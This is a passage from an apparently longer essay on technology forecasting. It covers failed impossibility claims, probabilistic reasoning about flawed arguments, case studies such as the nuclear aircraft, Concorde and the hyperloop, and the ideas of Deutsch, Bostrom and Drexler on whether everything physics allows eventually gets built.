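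If Czerski is right, physicists who said in 1989 that fusion could not occur measurably anywhere near everyday temperatures went too far. They would still have been right to reject Pons and Fleischmann's claim, because no one has produced the reported heat reliably or detected the radiation that should accompany it. Research that grew out of this work may even prove useful. Berkeley Lab (2026) describes a patent-pending way to trigger fusion in metals with particles from a radioactive source. It would need no accelerator and could serve as a neutron source that can be switched off.

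### Why the verdicts held

The calculations that seemed to rule out flight and Moon rockets described particular machines and did not apply to others. A conservation law compares what goes into a device with what comes out, so a cleverer design can't get around it. The law still has to be applied to the right quantities, though. Bickerton also relied on conservation of energy, but his calculation included the energy needed to lift fuel that a rocket leaves behind.

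Physicists have also tested the conservation laws in many unrelated ways, from steam engines and chemical reactions to particle collisions, and a mistake in one kind of experiment would not recur in all the others. Conservation of energy was seriously challenged around 1930, when energy seemed to be missing from beta decay. Niels Bohr was willing to accept that energy is conserved only on average, but the law was vindicated when physicists discovered the neutrino, which Wolfgang Pauli had proposed to account for the missing energy.

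There is a theoretical reason as well. In 1918 the mathematician Emmy Noether proved, for theories of the usual mathematical form, that energy is conserved if the laws of physics stay the same over time, and momentum if they are the same everywhere. A working EmDrive would therefore have upset much more than rocket engineering. (In an expanding universe the first condition fails on the largest scales, and light loses energy as it crosses space. Nobody can build a wheel that size.)

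The other three verdicts could be wrong without any conservation law being wrong. JASON's rests on the enormous gap between what the technology needs and what anyone can build. The hafnium verdict rests mainly on failed replications. The cold fusion verdict rests on failed replications, missing neutrons and a calculation about metals that physicists are still revising.

### How sure can anyone be?

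A person who accepts an impossibility argument should still allow for a mistake in it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out how to do this for predictions of disaster, and their formula works equally well for inventions. Let $X$ be the event that the technology works and $A$ the event that the argument against it is sound. Then

$P(X) = P(A)\,P(X\mid A) + P(\neg A)\,P(X\mid \neg A)$

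where $P(X\mid A)$ means the probability of $X$ if $A$ is true, and $\neg A$ means "not $A$". An expert who calls something impossible is saying that $P(X\mid A)$ is zero. The listener wants $P(X)$, which also depends on the second term.

Take an invented example. An argument, if sound, leaves a technology one chance in a million. The argument has a 5% chance of containing a serious flaw, and if it is flawed, the technology has a 20% chance of working. Then

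$P(X) = 0.95\times0.000001 + 0.05\times0.20 \approx 0.01$

The probability is about 1%, ten thousand times the expert's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so it would hardly change if the expert had said one in a trillion.

Ord and colleagues use retractions to get a rough lower bound on how often arguments are flawed. One analysis of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of them if all received the scrutiny that the leading journals get. Long arguments are more likely to contain an error. An influential safety study for a particle collider put the risk of disaster below two in a billion per year. Its argument had about thirty steps, and even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each would make the whole argument wrong about 0.3% of the time. After the collider had run for five years, two other researchers noticed a gap in the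 reasoning and repaired it.

Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws into errors of theory, model and calculation. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test understood the physics but left a reaction of lithium-7 out of their model, so they expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. Ord and colleagues cite Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old as a failure of theory, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the planet. It was also partly a failure of the model. In 1895 Kelvin's former assistant John Perry showed that the same measurements allow an age of billions of years if heat moves more easily through the Earth's interior than Kelvin had assumed.

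The hardest number to choose is $P(X\mid \neg A)$, the chance that the technology works if the argument against it is flawed. Finding a flaw only restores the chance the technology had before anyone made the argument, and does not show that it works. For most proposals, that chance is close to the base rate. With a base rate of 5% instead of the 20% above, the answer falls from 1% to 0.25%.

For perpetual motion, both factors in the second term are tiny. A generous estimate might give a one in a million chance that energy conservation fails at the scale of a workshop and, if it does, a one in 10,000 chance that a given inventor's wheel exploits the failure. The wheel then has a one in ten billion chance of working. Such estimates depend on judgment, and experts can be overconfident. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) records that the physicist Michelangelo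 Mangano spoke of a probability below $10^{-40}$ that the Large Hadron Collider would create a disastrous black hole. That figure may be fair if the physical argument is sound, but no one can be that certain of having made no mistake.

Independent arguments reduce the doubt. If two arguments against a technology each have a 5% chance of being flawed, both are flawed only 0.25% of the time, and the 1% in the first example falls to 0.05%. This holds only if the flaws are independent. Against cold fusion, the missing neutrons and the missing heat are partly separate evidence, since a faulty heat measurement would not stop a laboratory from detecting neutrons. The many failed replications are less independent than they look. If most of the laboratories put too little deuterium into their palladium, as defenders of cold fusion maintain, together those failures are only slightly stronger evidence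 than a single failure.

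## Why do technologies that physics allows still fail?

A technology can be physically possible and still fail. The American nuclear-powered aircraft is a well-documented example. It violated no law of nature, and experts called it feasible.

### The nuclear-powered aircraft

A bomber powered by a reactor instead of conventional fuel could stay up for days and reach any target in the world. The US Air Force began studying the idea in 1946. In 1948, a group convened by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thought success was very likely if the government paid for it. According to *Giving Wings To The Atom*, the group expected the work to take 15 to 20 years and cost $2 billion. A longer study concluded in 1951 that nuclear flight was technically feasible.

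GAO, the auditor of the US Congress, later reviewed the effort to build a nuclear-powered aircraft. Engineers pursued two designs. In General Electric's, air passed through a compressor, took up heat from the reactor, turned a turbine and left through a nozzle. In Pratt & Whitney's, liquid metal carried heat from the reactor to radiators inside the engine. In January 1956, General Electric ran a jet engine on the ground using only reactor heat. A converted bomber made 47 test flights, some with a working reactor on board, but ordinary engines powered the plane.

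Nuclear-powered aircraft had problems with heat and weight. A kerosene engine burns its fuel in the air itself, so the surrounding metal can stay cooler, but a reactor's solid fuel elements have to be hotter than the air they heat. In 1959 General Electric expected 26,000 pounds of thrust from a version of the engine that heated the air to about 820°C, and 42,000 pounds from one that heated it to about 930°C, which needed a better fuel element. A reactor also needed a large surface to transfer enough heat, and a larger reactor needed a heavier shield. In 1956 the Air Force gave up a planned bomber that was to cruise on nuclear power and burn chemical fuel for a supersonic dash. With the materials available, the bomber would have been too heavy and its dash too short.

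The first flight stayed about five years away.

| Date of plan | First flight on nuclear power | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| April 1952 | 1956 or 1957 | 4 to 5 |
| September 1955 | Second half of 1960 | 5 |
| July 1960 | Mid-1965 | 5 |

Meanwhile, the alternatives to nuclear aircraft improved. The Air Force had also started work on ballistic missiles in 1946, and in January 1957 three ordinary B-52 bombers flew round the world without landing, refuelling in the air. In 1959 the Deputy Secretary of Defense said that nuclear aircraft offered no substantial improvement over chemically fuelled ones. The Pentagon's research director wrote that the programme was at least four years from flying an aircraft that could "just barely fly".

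President Kennedy cancelled the atomic airplane programme in March 1961, after it had cost $1,040 million. He estimated that a first experimental flight would cost at least another billion dollars, and thought the prospect of a militarily useful aircraft was very remote. General Electric disputed both judgments, according to The Daily Mirror's *Kennedy Kills Project to Build Atomic Airplane* (2011).

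GAO criticised the government for repeatedly changing the programme's goals, and doubted that any project so complex could succeed that way. The changes delayed the programme. But the unused buildings and designs that the auditors identified had cost about $20 million, or 2% of the total, so waste of that kind does not explain the failure.

Kennedy's figures imply a total cost of at least $2 billion, and under the last schedule the aircraft would have flown in 1965. Both the cost and the date are close to the 1948 forecast. The experts who called nuclear flight feasible may well have been right, but by 1959 the Joint Chiefs of Staff could not name a mission that required it.

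### Supersonic airliners

Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003 and cut the journey from London to New York to about three and a half hours. But developing it cost the British and French governments well over £1 billion, compared with the £150 to £170 million they had expected in 1962. Inflation caused part of the increase. Only 14 aircraft entered airline service.

Fuel was one reason Concorde failed. An aircraft in level flight needs thrust equal to its weight divided by its ratio of lift to drag. That ratio was about 17 for a jumbo jet and about 7 for Concorde at twice the speed of sound, so Concorde needed more than twice as much thrust per ton. It burned roughly as much fuel crossing the Atlantic as a jumbo jet with four times the seats. National Geographic's *Supersonic Flight Didn’t End With Concorde. It’s (Quietly) Coming Back* (2026) attributes Concorde's end to high fares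 and half-empty flights, followed by a fatal crash in 2000 and the slump in air travel after September 2001.

Noise was the other reason. In 1964 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had military jets make 1,253 sonic booms over Oklahoma City in six months to test public tolerance, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Supersonic flight is making a comeback decades after the Concorde* (2026). By the end, more than a quarter of the residents surveyed said they could not learn to live with the booms. Congress stopped funding Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971, and in 1973 the FAA banned civil supersonic flight over land. The ban closed off routes such as New York to Los Angeles, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Pan Am and TWA had given up their options to buy Concorde a few months before it took effect, though they probably expected it.

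The ban may soon end. In June 2026 the FAA proposed replacing it with a noise limit, and it hopes to finish the new rules by mid-2027. That same month NASA's X-59, a research aircraft whose very long nose weakens the shock wave, flew faster than sound for the first time, and witnesses reported a quiet thump.

The American company Boom Supersonic wants to avoid sonic booms over land by flying more slowly there. Sound travels at about 295 metres per second in the cold air at cruising height and 340 near the ground. If an aircraft flies slower than 340 metres per second, its shock waves bend upward before they reach the ground. In still air it can therefore fly at up to about 1.15 times the local speed of sound (340/295), or somewhat more with a headwind or over hot ground. Ordinary airliners cruise at about 0.85 times the speed of sound, so passengers over land would travel about a third faster,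 much less than the doubling Concorde offered over the sea.

Boom's small test aircraft has flown this way without an audible boom, but the planned airliner, Overture, still has no engine. InternetUA's *Повернення надзвукової авіації* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, says that Rolls-Royce left the project in 2022 and three other manufacturers declined to join, so Boom is developing its own engine. Boom first fired the engine's core on 21 November 2026. It still has to finish testing the core, build the complete engine and get it certified, according to Ryan's *Boom Supersonic Fires Prototype Engine Core for First Time* (2026). The same core will first go into gas turbines that generate electricity for data centres. Boom has about 130 orders and pre-orders for Overture, some from United Airlines, whose chief executive said in October that the official date of 2029 was "not going to happen",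 according to Slashdot's *Supersonic Airliner In Doubt As Company Shifts to Powering AI Data Centers* (2026).

### IBM's superconducting computer

A Josephson junction is two superconductors separated by an insulating layer a few nanometres thick. It can switch in a few trillionths of a second and gives off far less heat than a transistor. The heat mattered to IBM because a very fast computer has to be very small, since a signal travels at most 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second. Transistors packed that tightly overheat. From the mid-1960s IBM worked towards a mainframe built from these junctions, which would sit in liquid helium and run many times faster than any machine then on sale. The project grew to more than a hundred people and cost roughly $100 million, some of it from the National Security Agency.

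The logic circuits worked, but the fast memory chip did not work reliably. The current that a junction can carry depends exponentially on the thickness of its insulating layer, so tiny variations in thickness among thousands of junctions could ruin a chip. In 1983 IBM's managers expected the memory to take about two more years. They judged that by then the machine would not be far enough ahead of silicon to justify its cost and the need for helium cooling, so they ended the project.

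A lead over an improving rival does not last. If a new device is $L$ times as fast as the old one, and the old one doubles in speed every $T$ years, the lead is gone after

$T\log_2 L$

years. With a tenfold lead and a doubling every three years, that is ten years. IBM had been at work for longer than that.

Japanese researchers continued the work and had a small Josephson computer running by 1990. Josephson junctions are also a central part of the qubits in the quantum computers that IBM and Google build today, a kind of machine the original project was not trying to make.

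### Hyperloop

In August 2013 Elon Musk published a plan to send passenger pods from Los Angeles to San Francisco in 35 minutes through a tube at a thousandth of normal air pressure. He put the cost at $6 billion and the fare at $20. The physics is sound, since drag falls roughly in proportion to the density of the air.

Virgin Hyperloop, the best-funded hyperloop company, raised about $450 million and built a 500-metre test tube in Nevada. In November 2020 two employees rode through it at 172 kilometres per hour, slower than many ordinary trains. The company closed at the end of 2023 without a contract to build a line.

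Speed made the route expensive. Musk planned for 1,220 kilometres per hour, or about 340 metres per second, and wanted passengers to feel no more than half of $g$. A curve then needs a radius of at least

$r = v^2/(0.5g) \approx 23$ kilometres

which few motorways follow for long, although he had hoped to save on land by building along one. Leaked estimates from 2016 for a line around San Francisco Bay came to between $84 million and $121 million per mile, compared with $11.5 million in Musk's plan.

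The tube would also have carried few people. A pod with 28 seats every 30 seconds provides 3,360 seats an hour, while the bullet trains between Tokyo and Osaka offer more than 15,000 in each direction. Running the pods closer together is difficult, because a pod braking at half of $g$ takes nearly 12 kilometres to stop, and pods 30 seconds apart are only 10 kilometres apart. Governments that wanted a fast line could buy a proven train that carried several times as many people.

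### Fusion power

In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would find a controlled way to release fusion energy within two decades. His prediction failed in 1975, as have many later ones. At the end of 2026 no fusion plant was supplying electricity to a grid.

The largest fusion project is ITER, an international reactor in southern France that will confine hot hydrogen with magnets. In 2006 its partners expected to build it for about €5 billion and start it in 2016. The cost has since passed €20 billion. Under the 2024 schedule, research will begin in 2034 and the reactor will start using full fusion fuel in 2039.

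Laser fusion has come further on one measure. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California fired 2.05 megajoules of laser light at a fuel capsule and got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy out. In April 2025 it got 8.6 megajoules from about the same amount of light. But the lasers draw some 300 megajoules from the grid for each shot. A power station breaks even only if

$\eta_L\,G\,\eta_T > 1$

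where $\eta_L$ is the share of the electricity that becomes laser light, $G$ the fusion energy per unit of light and $\eta_T$ the share of the heat that becomes electricity. With $\eta_T$ at 40% and a modern laser at 10%, $G$ must exceed 25, about six times the 2025 result. With the facility's own lasers, which date from the 1990s and which nobody designed for efficiency, it would have to exceed 350.

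Private companies have set earlier dates. Helion agreed in 2023 to supply Microsoft with fusion electricity starting in 2028. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which has raised about $3 billion, said in 2025 that by 2027 it would get more energy out of its fuel than it puts in.

Every prediction of fusion power by a date now past has been wrong, but the prediction that fusion will some day supply power is still open. Measured results have improved enormously since Bhabha's time, and people will certainly want electricity in 2050, whereas demand for the nuclear aircraft was never as secure. But fusion's rivals are improving too, and solar panels and batteries have become much cheaper while physicists worked on fusion. Cheap fuel from seawater helps less than it seems to, because fuel is already a small part of the cost of an ordinary nuclear power station, so a fusion station would need to be cheap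 to build.

### LK-99

On 22 July 2023 a group in Seoul posted papers claiming that LK-99, a compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen, superconducts at ordinary pressure and at temperatures up to 127°C. No known physical law forbids this, and researchers had disproved a supposed 40-kelvin limit on superconductivity in 1986. A video showed a flake of the material half floating over a magnet.

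Traders on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, bet on whether other laboratories would confirm the claim. The price, which can be read as a probability, rose above 50% at the start of August, after new videos and a Berkeley calculation that some readers took as support. It fell below 10% by about mid-month as failed tests came in. Chinese physicists traced the sudden fall in resistance to copper sulphide, an impurity that changes structure at about 104°C, and ordinary magnetism explained the floating. A group in Stuttgart grew pure crystals and found that they were insulators.

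The price at the start of August was too high even given the evidence available that week. People had announced room-temperature superconductors many times before, and none had survived testing. To go from 1% to 50%, someone needed evidence that was 99 times as likely to come from a real superconductor as from a false alarm. A flake with one edge still resting on the magnet was much weaker evidence, since many non-superconducting materials do the same.

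### Causes of failure

| Technology | Main cause | Other causes |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-powered aircraft | Missing component: a light reactor that could run hot enough | Better rivals (missiles, refuelled bombers) |
| Concorde | Cost | Weak demand, regulation |
| Josephson computer | Better rival: silicon | Missing component: fast memory |
| Hyperloop | Cost | Weak demand, better rival (trains) |
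| Fusion power (late) | Missing components, such as long-lasting reactor walls | Cost |
| LK-99 | False claim | |

The six cases were chosen because they are famous, so they don't show how common each cause is, and they leave out technologies that people could have built but chose not to. They do show how causes combine. A missing component seldom ends a project by itself, but it causes a delay in which a rival improves or the customer loses interest, as happened to both the nuclear aircraft and the Josephson computer.

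A physicist asked in advance whether these technologies were possible could have said little about most of the causes of their failure. Of the six, only LK-99 failed because its inventors' claims about the physics were wrong.

### Conditions and routes

Suppose a technology works only if five conditions all hold: the engine, the materials, the price, the permits and the customers, for instance. If each has a 70% chance and they are independent, the chance that all five hold is

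$0.7^5 \approx 0.17$

or 17%. Each condition is likely, and the technology still probably fails.

This arithmetic is easy to misuse. A critic who splits each condition into two and gives all ten a 70% chance gets 3% without having learned anything new. To be consistent, the critic would have to give each half about 84%. The conditions may also depend on one another, since a team that can solve one hard problem is more likely to solve the next.

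The pseudonymous essayist Gwern has a more basic objection. In *Technology Forecasting* he argues that pessimists fix on one design and show that one of its steps will probably fail, whereas most goals can be reached by several routes and fail only if every route does. A critic of the Wright brothers could have proved that their methods would never reproduce the flight of a bird, and this would have had no bearing on whether people could fly. The Manhattan Project tried several ways of producing bomb material in parallel and needed only one to work. If a goal has five independent routes and each has the 17% chance just calculated, the chance that at least one succeeds is

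$1-(1-0.17)^5 \approx 0.60$

So the same 17% can belong to a technology that will probably fail and to a goal that people will probably reach.

Gwern accepts that success sometimes does depend on a chain of conditions, as when a law of physics blocks every route or every route passes through one difficult step. He compares two ways of producing a human genome with chosen traits. Selecting among embryos over many generations in the laboratory depends on turning stem cells into eggs and sperm, and probably only one procedure for that would work. The alternative is to synthesise the genome from scratch, for which chemists have many methods. He expected synthesis to come first, although embryo selection had a head start.

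Between these extremes, routes often share some of their conditions. If two of the five 70% conditions are common to every route, the chance of success is

$0.7^2\times\left[1-(1-0.7^3)^5\right] \approx 0.43$

and no number of extra routes can raise it above 49%. The nuclear aircraft had two routes, but both needed heat-resistant materials, a tolerable shield and a military purpose. Magnetic and laser fusion differ greatly in how they heat the fuel, yet most versions of either need walls that survive years of neutron bombardment, a way to breed tritium for fuel, and a competitive price. Someone also has to pay for every route. The Manhattan Project could do so because money hardly mattered to it, which is rarely true of a company.

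Having many ways to reach a goal tends to make success more likely, but it also makes any particular invention less likely to be needed. The Air Force wanted to strike distant targets, and missiles let it do so. Computer makers wanted faster machines and got them using silicon. Forecasting whether a specific design will succeed by a given date therefore requires assessing the chain of conditions it must meet, allowing for problems that people may fix along the way. If the question is only whether people will reach the goal by some means, the forecaster can count the possible routes, after separating out any conditions they share.

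### How little "possible" tells

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that experts label 50 of 1,000 proposals impossible and the other 950 possible, and that 1 of the 50 and 95 of the 950 succeed. The overall success rate is 9.6%. A proposal labeled impossible has a 2% chance of success, while one labeled possible has a 10% chance, which is barely above the overall rate because nearly every proposal gets that label.

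A forecaster who predicts success for every technology labelled possible and failure for the rest is right 14.4% of the time, correctly predicting 95 successes and 49 failures. A forecaster who ignores the labels and always predicts failure is right 90.4% of the time.

The forecaster with the second score found none of the 96 successes, despite the impressive score. "Heuristics That Almost Always Work", a 2022 essay by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, describes this problem. In the essay, a futurist says that every newly announced revolutionary technology will change nothing. The futurist has an excellent record, but could be replaced by a rock with the same message carved into it. Similarly, a security guard who attributes every noise to the wind is right 99.9% of the time, but is of no use on the one night when there are robbers.

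Counting right and wrong answers hides the difference between the rock and a good forecaster. Suppose a forecaster could pick out 190 of the 1,000 proposals that included 76 of the successes. Each of the 190 would have a 40% chance of success, four times the average, but would still be more likely to fail. If forced to answer yes or no, the forecaster would therefore say no every time, as the rock does, and get the same score of 90.4%.

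The forecasts differ in value when investors act on them. Suppose each proposal costs $1 million to try and each success returns $20 million. An investor who follows the rock backs nothing and makes nothing. Backing all 1,000 proposals gains $920 million. Backing only those the experts label possible gains $950 million, so the labels are worth $30 million, even though they are right only 14.4% of the time. Backing only the good forecaster's 190 picks gains $1,330 million.

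Alexander also warns that such rules can produce false confidence. Suppose a listener gives a new invention a 0.1% chance of changing the world, then lowers the figure to 0.001% after several experts say it won't. If the experts relied on the same rule of thumb as the listener, they added no evidence, and the figure should have stayed at 0.1%.

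## Does everything that physics allows get built in the end?

The nuclear-powered aircraft, the hyperloop and IBM's superconducting computer had all failed by the time people judged them. Someone who trusts physical possibility can reply that people judged them too early, because somebody will eventually build whatever the laws of nature allow. The physicist David Deutsch and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have given the most careful versions of this reply. Deutsch makes a claim about what people could do if they learned enough, while Bostrom makes one about what they will do.

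### Deutsch's dichotomy

Deutsch, one of the founders of quantum computing, argues in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity* that every imaginable physical transformation is either forbidden by the laws of nature or "achievable, given the right knowledge". (A set of reader's notes, *The Beginning of Infinity by David Deutsch*, reproduces the passage.)

The argument works by contradiction, and Deutsch (2012), in *Constructor Theory*, gives it in a few lines.

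1. Suppose that no law of nature forbids a certain transformation, and yet nobody ever brings it about.
2. This may be an accident of history. Perhaps nobody tried, or those who tried lacked the knowledge or the wealth. In that case the transformation was achievable all along.
3. Otherwise there is an obstacle that would remain whatever anyone learned.
4. A true statement that such an obstacle exists would express a law of nature.
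5. That law would forbid the transformation, which contradicts the starting assumption. So there is no such obstacle.

Step 4 is the weak one, because an obstacle can be permanent without being a law of physics. An enormous machine might need more matter than anyone can ever reach in an expanding universe. Most physicists would attribute that limit to the universe's initial conditions, which they don't consider laws. Deutsch hopes to derive those conditions from laws as well, as part of a larger project called constructor theory.

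Constructor theory is an attempt to restate physics as a list of which transformations people or things can cause, which they can't, and why. A constructor is anything that can cause a transformation and stay able to do it again. A catalyst is one, and a factory is roughly one. A task specifies starting states and the results that a constructor must produce from them. Deutsch calls a task possible if the laws of nature set no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately something could perform it or on how well that thing could keep its ability. The verdict depends on the resources the task includes. Turning one gram of hydrogen into two grams of gold, for example, is impossible with less than

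$E = (M-m)c^2 \approx 9\times10^{13}$ joules

where $M$ is the mass of the gold and $m$ that of the hydrogen. That is about 25 gigawatt-hours of electricity. With enough energy above that minimum, the task is possible.

Constructor theory is still a proposal. *Tests of constructor theory* (Marletto, Deutsch and Vedral, 2026) keeps essentially the same definition of a possible task and reviews experiments that bear on the theory, including some on tasks that are possible even though their reverses are not. The dichotomy could hold even if parts of the theory are wrong, but Deutsch's answer about the beginning of the universe depends on the whole theory being right.

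Deutsch does not count building the constructor or collecting the materials as part of performing a task, so a task that takes an hour could need a thousand years of preparation. He calls the version that includes these preliminaries "pharaonic", after the biblical pharaoh who made the Israelites find their own materials for bricks. People who ask whether fusion power will arrive by 2040 are asking about the pharaonic version, and they also need to allow for the time it takes to discover the right knowledge.

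In John Horgan's interview *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, Deutsch says that only the laws of physics can make it impossible to create knowledge. But suppose someone encrypts a file with a random 256-bit key and then loses the key. The missing knowledge is a number of about 78 digits, which any laptop could use to open the file at once. A machine trying a billion billion keys a second would need about $10^{51}$ years to find it. Unless the cipher has a weakness, nobody will ever read the file.

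Deutsch could reply that opening the file without the key within a century is a different task, one that the laws of nature forbid. That would save the dichotomy, but forecasters would then have to know how long the search for the missing knowledge would take before they could tell which side a technology falls on, and that is what they wanted to find out. Most inventions are easier to find than a lost key, because a glider that nearly works gives its builder some idea of what to change, whereas a nearly correct key gives no clue. How much easier varies from one invention to the next, and the dichotomy does not help forecasters estimate it.

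### Bostrom's completion conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) predicts that if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", people will eventually have every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. He calls this the technological completion conjecture.

The conjecture's qualifiers make it more modest than it sounds. It is about capabilities, so the failure of a particular device doesn't refute it. The US Air Force never got its nuclear-powered bomber, but it got the ability to strike distant targets. Bostrom also says that people may obtain a capability without ever using it. The conjecture is limited to "important" and "basic" capabilities, so it doesn't require humanity to build every pointless thing that physics allows. But neither word has a sharp boundary, and a defender could always dismiss an awkward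 counterexample as unimportant. EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* drops both words in its summary and includes all possible technological capabilities, which makes the claim much harder to believe.

Bostrom's reason is that a neglected technology gets easier even when nobody works on it, because instruments and understanding improve for other purposes until a tiny effort is enough. DNA sequencing shows how much easier a task can become. The first human genome took an international project 13 years and about $3 billion, while a small laboratory can now sequence one in days for a few hundred dollars. Projects that need a thousand genomes, which were impractical in 1995, are now routine.

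He names two ways the conjecture could be false. One is that a technology might be so difficult that people would never manage it, even with unlimited time. The lost key is a small example of this. The other is that people might be able to develop the technology but choose never to do so.

### Drexler's exploratory engineering

Applying the conjecture requires knowing which future technologies are possible. Bostrom recommends a method from the American engineer Eric Drexler, who has called it both "theoretical applied science" and exploratory engineering. An engineer designs a machine that nobody can yet make and uses established physics to work out whether it would function. Because the aim is a reliable answer rather than the best machine, the engineer picks designs that are easy to analyse and leaves wide margins for error. If the analysis is right, future engineers should be able to do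 at least as well, but the analysis does not show when. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky did something similar in 1903 when he worked out that a rocket burning liquid hydrogen and oxygen could leave the Earth, but no rocket burned that mixture in flight until 1963.

Drexler's main application was molecular manufacturing, which he described for general readers in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and for engineers in *Nanosystems* (1992). Tiny machines called assemblers would hold reactive molecules and press them into place one after another, so that the finished object had every atom where its designer wanted it. One obvious worry is that heat makes small things shake. The typical wobble of a tip on an arm of stiffness $k_s$ is

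$\sigma = \sqrt{k_BT/k_s}$

where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ the temperature. With a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, which is far less than that of a single bond between carbon atoms, the wobble at room temperature is about 0.02 nanometres. Neighbouring atoms in diamond are 0.15 nanometres apart. A tip would stray by 0.1 nanometres in a given direction only about one time in a million, so shaking alone does not rule assemblers out.

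This sort of calculation is trustworthy because it depends almost entirely on stiffness and temperature. Predicting what two molecules will do when a machine pushes them together is harder, and the chemist Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, focused his criticism there. In 2001 he argued that a chemical reaction involves around ten atoms at once, and that there would be no room for all the "fingers" needed to control them. He also argued that the atoms would stick to the fingers.

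The two men debated this in letters that the magazine *Chemical & Engineering News* printed in December 2003. Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers. He pointed to the ribosome, the molecular machine in every living cell that joins amino acids into proteins in an order set by genetic instructions. Smalley granted that ribosomes and enzymes work, but said that they work in water and that living things cannot make steel or a crystal of silicon. Drexler said his machines would work without water and would steer reactions by holding the molecules in position. Smalley answered that pressing two molecules together does not make them react as intended.

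Neither Drexler nor Smalley won their debate about molecular assemblers outright. Smalley's "fingers" argument applied to one design, and he named no physical law that assemblers would break. The ribosome shows that a molecular machine can follow a programme, but it uses a small set of reactions that evolution had billions of years to refine. Drexler needed to show that dry machines could reliably carry out enough different reactions, and he had only calculations.

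Congress had meanwhile asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, whether manufacturing of this kind was feasible. Its 2006 review left the question open. The committee found that researchers could calculate how such systems might perform, but could not reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates, speed and efficiency they would eventually achieve. It recommended funding experiments whose results could be compared with the calculations.

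Experimenters have since managed parts of it. In 2003 physicists in Osaka used the tip of a microscope to pull a chosen silicon atom out of a surface and put one back, by mechanical force alone. In 2013 chemists in Manchester made a molecule that moves along a track, picks up three amino acids and joins them in order. It took hours to make each link, while a bacterial ribosome makes more than ten a second. Biochemists now routinely design new proteins, which Drexler had proposed in 1981 as a first step. But no one has built a general-purpose assembler. Drexler has mostly been careful about dates, though in 1995 he told *Wired* magazine that he guessed the first one would arrive in 2015.

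### Right about what, wrong about when

Drexler may yet prove right about assemblers and wrong only about the 2015 date. Gwern argues in *Timing Technology* that good technological forecasts usually get the technology right and the timing wrong. His main example is Stewart Brand's 1988 book about the MIT Media Lab. The researchers Brand met expected much of what became ordinary life in the following decades, including pocket-sized computers. Hardly any of them made a fortune from it, because they started a few years too early or too late and others profited instead.

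He has many other examples. Engineers showed a videophone at the New York World's Fair in 1964, and its failure became a standard joke about experts who don't understand what the public wants. People explained that nobody would want to put on make-up to answer the phone. In 2012 he watched his aunt make a video call to her daughter on an iPhone, and concluded that the early videophones had not been good enough. The online shop Pets.com collapsed in 2000, but Chewy, which also sells pet food online, was worth about $30 billion in mid-2021.

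Gwern argues that a technology has to wait for its last bottleneck to clear, and that nobody can predict when that will happen to within a year or two. A founder who starts too soon runs out of money, and one who waits for proof loses to somebody else. He concludes that a correct forecast is nearly useless to an individual but valuable to a society, which can make many small bets and retry failed ideas as the parts improve. But bottlenecks cannot explain every delay. Palmer Luckey, who founded the virtual reality company Oculus, told an interviewer that someone could have built its headset in 2007 for a few thousand dollars, but nobody was paying attention.

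The evidence that forecasters correctly predict which technologies will succeed is weaker than the evidence that they get the timing wrong. Gwern picked Brand's book because its predictions came true. Most of them concerned electronics, which was improving faster than almost anything else, so many ideas about small computers were bound to work eventually. The flying cars and undersea cities predicted in the same decades get much less attention.

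Another problem is that a prediction that people will build something "some day" could come true tomorrow, but no amount of waiting can prove it false. Bostrom partly answers this by arguing that distant events are sometimes easier to predict than near ones. For example, we may not know where a traveller will be in an hour but still know that she will have arrived five hours from now. We can predict her arrival because we know her destination and the length of the trip.

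A long wait can still count against an undated prediction if its defender is willing to name a rate. Suppose that someone in 1986 was 90% sure that people can build an assembler, and thought that, if they can, each year brings a 2% chance of success. The chance of waiting 40 years for nothing is then $0.98^{40}\approx0.45$, and the person's confidence in 2026 should be

$\dfrac{0.9\times0.45}{0.9\times0.45+0.1}\approx0.80$

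With a yearly chance of 10%, confidence would have fallen to 12%, but with a yearly chance of 0.1%, it would still be 90%. The same forty years are therefore strong evidence against an optimist who expected assemblers soon, but little evidence against one who gave no date.

### Technologies that people turned down

The conjecture would also fail if people could develop an important capability but chose never to. The research group AI Impacts looks for possible examples in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which covers cases where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm that would mainly fall on others.

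Solar geoengineering, for example, would cool the Earth by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere, as large volcanic eruptions do. *Resisted Technological Temptation* (AI Impacts, 2023) estimates that it would directly cost $1 to $10 billion a year and that by mid-century the benefit to the world would be roughly a thousand times that. For decades climate scientists treated the subject as taboo and published only one or two papers a year on it. After the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen broke the taboo in 2006, the number rose to more than 50 a year by 2009, but outdoor experiments proved much harder to carry out. Harvard's SCoPEx project would have been the world's first outdoor test of the method, according to *Do Small Outdoor Geoengineering Experiments Require Governance?* (Jinnah, Talati and colleagues, 2024). The university cancelled it in March 2024. *Harvard shuts down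 geoengineering experiment* (Harvey, 2024) reports that opposition from environmentalists and Indigenous residents had prevented the field tests.

The opposition partly sustains itself. Governments won't use the method until someone shows it is safe, and opponents of experiments argue that nobody has done so.

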